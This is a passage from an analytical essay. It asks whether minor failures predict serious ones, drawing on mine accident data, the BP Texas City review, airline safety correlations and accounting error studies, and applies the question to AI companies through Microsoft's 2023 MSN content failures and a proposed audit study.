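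Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio. For *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) tried to find the research behind it, but even a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same degree. In the late 1980s, Taubitz, a safety director at General Motors, noticed that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to those causing sprains. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz found Heinrich's triangle "a huge barrier" to persuading senior managers.

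Manuele still thinks that severe accidents have warning signs. Heinrich blamed 88% of accidents on workers' unsafe acts, but Manuele, who has reviewed more than 1,700 investigation reports, attributes most of the causes to systems that management controls. He describes a company that declined to replace a failing gas alarm, cut its maintenance staff by a third and let people skip a required gas test, until one of them died. The maintenance backlog might have predicted that death, although minor injuries such as sprained ankles would not have.

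Moore, Yorio and colleagues tested the first of Heinrich's ideas on 27,466 American mines in *Heinrich Revisited* (2020). They used official records from 2000 to 2012, which included 772 deaths, to calculate whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there the next year. They did this with and without adjusting for the hours worked at the mine.

| At the mine in the previous year | Chance of a fatal event, unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked |
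|---|---|---|
| One more near miss | 8% higher | 2% higher |
| One more reportable injury without lost days | 19% higher | 1% higher (could be chance) |
| One more injury with lost or restricted days | 10% higher | 1% higher (could be chance) |
| One more permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 37% higher |
| More than 100 lost or restricted days, compared with none | 17 times as high | 2.7 times as high |

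Most of the effect disappears after adjusting for hours worked, because large mines have more accidents of every kind. For AI companies, the equivalent adjustment is for the number of artifacts produced. Comparing companies by their number of embarrassing failures without that adjustment is like using the unadjusted figures in the middle column.

The right-hand column may understate the effect, because hours worked are so closely related to injuries that adjusting for them can remove some of it. Moore and colleagues therefore treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds. Even at the lower bound, a mine with more than 100 lost days had well over twice the risk of a mine with none. But only the more serious categories and the near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment.

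The causes of mine incidents differed widely by severity. Powered haulage caused 29% of the deaths but only 0.4% of the near misses. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses and 9% of the deaths. Handling materials caused a third of the injuries with lost days but isn't among the ten leading causes of death. Minor incidents still had some power to predict deaths, even though many of the deaths had different causes. Perhaps badly run mines have more incidents of every kind. The claim that small failures predict wider governance weaknesses assumes the same about badly run AI companies.

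### BP's good injury record

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP appointed an outside panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, failed alarms and other faults that can lead to an explosion.

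BP had greatly improved its injury rates and took them as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that this had created "a false sense of confidence". The US Chemical Safety Board found that the federal workplace safety regulator's focus on sites with high injury rates had likewise drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes. CBS News reported that the regulator had carried out only one process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

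A low rate of minor accidents therefore didn't show that major ones were unlikely. Other small failures would have been a better guide. The panel found overdue equipment inspections, audits that repeatedly reported the same problems, and lessons that BP hadn't fully applied after incidents at its Grangemouth plant in Scotland in 2000. Some of this information never reached senior management because BP combined the refineries' figures first.

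For an AI company, the equivalent of an overdue inspection is an unanswered alarm or a skipped review. These lapses probably predict trouble in a medical chatbot better than clumsy captions do, and perfect captions would be no reason to trust the chatbot.

The panel found serious deficiencies at all five refineries, not just the one that had exploded. This supports the idea that a disaster in one part of a company can reflect the condition of the whole company. But Cherry Point had a very open and trusting atmosphere, which BP had failed to establish at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

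The panel's work is also limited as evidence for prediction because the panel studied one company, after a disaster, and concentrated on what was wrong. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how common the same weaknesses were at companies that hadn't had a disaster. The panel suspected that other companies had them too. The more common they were elsewhere, the less they would have helped anyone predict the explosion at BP.

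### Airline incidents and fatal crashes

Alexander Wang and Arnold Barnett, the MIT statistician who later assessed YouTube's sampling method, looked for the same pattern among airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). For major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, they compared the rate of nonfatal events with the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

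| Nonfatal events | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so passengers were, if anything, slightly safer on airlines with more nonfatal problems. Trends over time also did not fit the theory. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major airlines doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

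This is weaker evidence against the predictive claim than it seems. In a related comparison of the seven largest established airlines, Barnett and Wang found that the differences in risk of death from 1987 to 1996 could easily have been due to chance. USAir's risk was about five times that of its competitors in that decade, but only about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If airlines barely differ in their true risk, no measure can predict which one is more dangerous. With only ten airlines, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to pass the usual test of significance.

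The number of reported incidents may also depend on how willing an airline is to report them. An airline with careful crews and a good reporting system could report more incidents and have fewer deaths.

Another of Barnett and Wang's results may be more relevant to AI. Airlines from richer countries had a risk of about 1 in 8 million on domestic flights. On routes between rich and developing countries, their risk was 1 in 600,000, the same as for developing countries' airlines on those routes. The flying conditions seemed to matter more than the airline. Likewise, a company that summarizes news about crimes will have serious failures more often than one that writes titles for rows of laptops, even if the first company is better run.

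### Small mistakes in company accounts

The most favorable evidence that small failures predict wider governance weaknesses comes from accounting. If an error in a company's accounts is big enough to matter to investors, it is material, and the company has to formally restate its results. Managers can correct an immaterial error more quietly.

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, found that immaterial errors predicted later errors, both material and immaterial, as well as material weaknesses in the company's internal controls and letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission querying its reports. The sample contained 3,559 corrections from October 2008 to December 2015, according to Eller College of Management's *New Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control* (2021). Audit Analytics'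 *Literature Review*, which covers an earlier version of the study, identifies revisions, in which a company corrects its past figures, as an especially informative type of correction.

In the same years, the frequency of immaterial corrections rose from 4% to more than 10%, while the frequency of material corrections fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. Managers may have begun to catch problems before they became serious. A company with many small corrections may therefore be a worse risk than its competitors, even though a general rise in small corrections is a good sign. The same could be true of AI companies that start publishing their minor incidents.

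Some of the "immaterial" errors may not have been small. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Rachel Thompson of the University of Texas at El Paso reports that 45% of revisions met at least one standard for a material error. Managers who could lose pay after a formal restatement used revisions, which are less conspicuous, for 70.1% of their material errors, compared with 26.8% for other managers. Even if large errors labeled as small predict more large errors, that doesn't show that truly small ones do. AI companies can also choose labels that make failures seem small, for instance by calling a nationwide failure an experiment.

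Spelling mistakes are a cleaner test, since nobody would call them material. Gillette and colleagues measured a company's accounting resources by combining the number of spelling errors in its annual report with how long before the deadline it filed the report. The chance of a restatement in the following year was 7.3% in the worst tenth of companies and 5.7% in the best tenth. In two further analyses designed to isolate cause and effect, the figures were 8.2% against 5.2% and 8.2% against 4.5%.

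Sloppy reports predicted faulty accounts, but more than nine in ten of even the sloppiest companies didn't have to restate theirs. Sloppiness also predicted honest errors better than fraud. Once Gillette and colleagues allowed for managers' incentives to cheat, it did not separately predict restatements involving fraud. Similarly, a careless caption may suggest carelessness elsewhere in a company without suggesting that the company hides what it knows.

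Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, examined mistakes in 1,875 audit reports, from typos to missing required statements. Mistakes were more common when auditors were short of time. Reports with mistakes tended to precede small adjustments to the accounts, but not the more severe revisions and restatements. This is roughly the pattern in the mines, where minor injuries were poor predictors of deaths.

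Beyer and colleagues also tested the argument about shared staff. They calculated an error rate for each audit partner and then looked at the partner's clients outside the original sample. Partners with more mistakes in their reports also had more later adjustments at those clients. A customer worried about a medical chatbot might therefore learn more by asking whether the team behind the faulty captions also worked on the chatbot than by asking whether the same company made both.

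### Microsoft's run of failures in 2023

Microsoft's news pages had three widely reported failures in about three months. Ars Technica reported that in August 2023 MSN published a list of Ottawa tourist attractions that included a food bank. In September it published an apparently AI-written obituary that called Brandon Hunter, a former NBA player, "useless at 42". The poll about Lilie James's death followed in October.

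Suppose the press would report one such failure a year at a well-run news site of this size, and four a year at a badly run one. The chance of at least three reports in three months would be about 0.2% at the well-run site and 8% at the badly run one. Seeing that many reports would therefore be about 37 times as likely at the badly run site, which would raise a 20% probability of weak governance to about 90%.

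That figure is probably too high. Windows Central describes the obituary as an article republished via MSN, so the faulty text may have come from another publisher. Displaying it was still a failure, but not of the system that wrote polls. Excluding it leaves two failures and lowers the ratio to about 10.

The failures may also not have come to light independently. After the food bank story, reporters had a reason to watch Microsoft's news pages and a theme for the next article. If their attention made a report four times as likely at either kind of site, the ratio for three failures would be about 9.5. People also discuss Microsoft's case because it had several failures in a row. Among 100 well-run sites, about one would have such a run by chance every 14 months.

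Even so, the three failures are decent evidence of a weakness in how Microsoft checked its news pages. All of them involved hunger or death, so a rule sending sensitive subjects to an editor might have stopped each one. Microsoft also had months after the food bank story to look for similar risks.

The poll is much weaker evidence about Microsoft's other AI products. Outsiders don't know whether the news pages went through the same approvals as, say, the company's tools for programmers. Microsoft responded quickly to the poll, but the statement by Kit Thambiratnam, a general manager there, covered only polls on news articles. Evidence that Microsoft had then searched its other products for the same gap would have been reassuring about the whole company.

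### How public records distort the comparison

Ranking companies by their known AI failures has the same problem that Moore and colleagues had with large mines. At the same error rate, a company that produces ten times as many minor outputs will have ten times as many minor failures. Its important systems are probably larger too, so they will also fail more often. Minor failures and failures in important systems would then rise together across companies even if all the companies were equally well governed.

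Press attention also makes minor and major failures appear to go together. Reporters write about companies that readers recognize, and they examine both the captions and the chatbots of a famous company more closely than those of an obscure competitor.

Differences in disclosure can even reverse how companies rank. Suppose one company has 5 serious failures a year and publishes 80% of them, while another has 20 and publishes 10%. The public would know of four failures at the first and two at the second, so the company with a quarter of the failures would look twice as bad. Anthropic's two detailed accounts of declining quality in its models and its programming tool make a repeated problem easy to identify, whereas a company that published nothing would leave no such record.

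Dividing the number of failures by the number of outputs would correct for volume if companies published how many outputs they produce. Correcting for attention and disclosure is harder, because it requires an independent way to find failures.

### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would start by recruiting companies that run at least one minor generative feature and one important AI system. Auditors with access to the logs would randomly sample outputs from the minor features and calculate the number of serious errors per million. They would plant a known fault, visible only to dummy accounts, and measure how long the company took to notice it. They would also send test complaints and return three months later to check whether the faults had come back.

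Over the next two years, a second group of auditors would examine the important systems without knowing the first group's results. They would look for skipped safety tests and unanswered alarms, and measure the number of serious failures per million uses. Both groups would publish their definitions in advance so that nobody could later relabel a serious failure as minor.

The analysis would then test whether the results for minor features improve the prediction after controlling for output volume, company size and type of task. If they don't, a bad caption is no reason to distrust the company's chatbot. If only detection times and complaint handling improve the prediction, regulators should ask about those and pay less attention to the embarrassing output.

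A study of this question may not find enough companies that have suitable products and are willing to open their logs. Suppose 20% of the companies with well-run minor features mishandle something important, compared with 40% of the others. The study would need about 160 companies, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the figure for the others were 26%, the same relative gap that Gillette and colleagues found between the sloppiest and the most careful accounts, it would need more than 1,500.

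A single large company could run a smaller version of such a study on its own teams, much as Beyer and colleagues did with audit partners. With a few hundred features and good records, it could check whether the teams whose captions and summaries fail most often also have more trouble with their important products. The result would help the company decide which teams to review first, though it wouldn't show whether one company is better governed than another.
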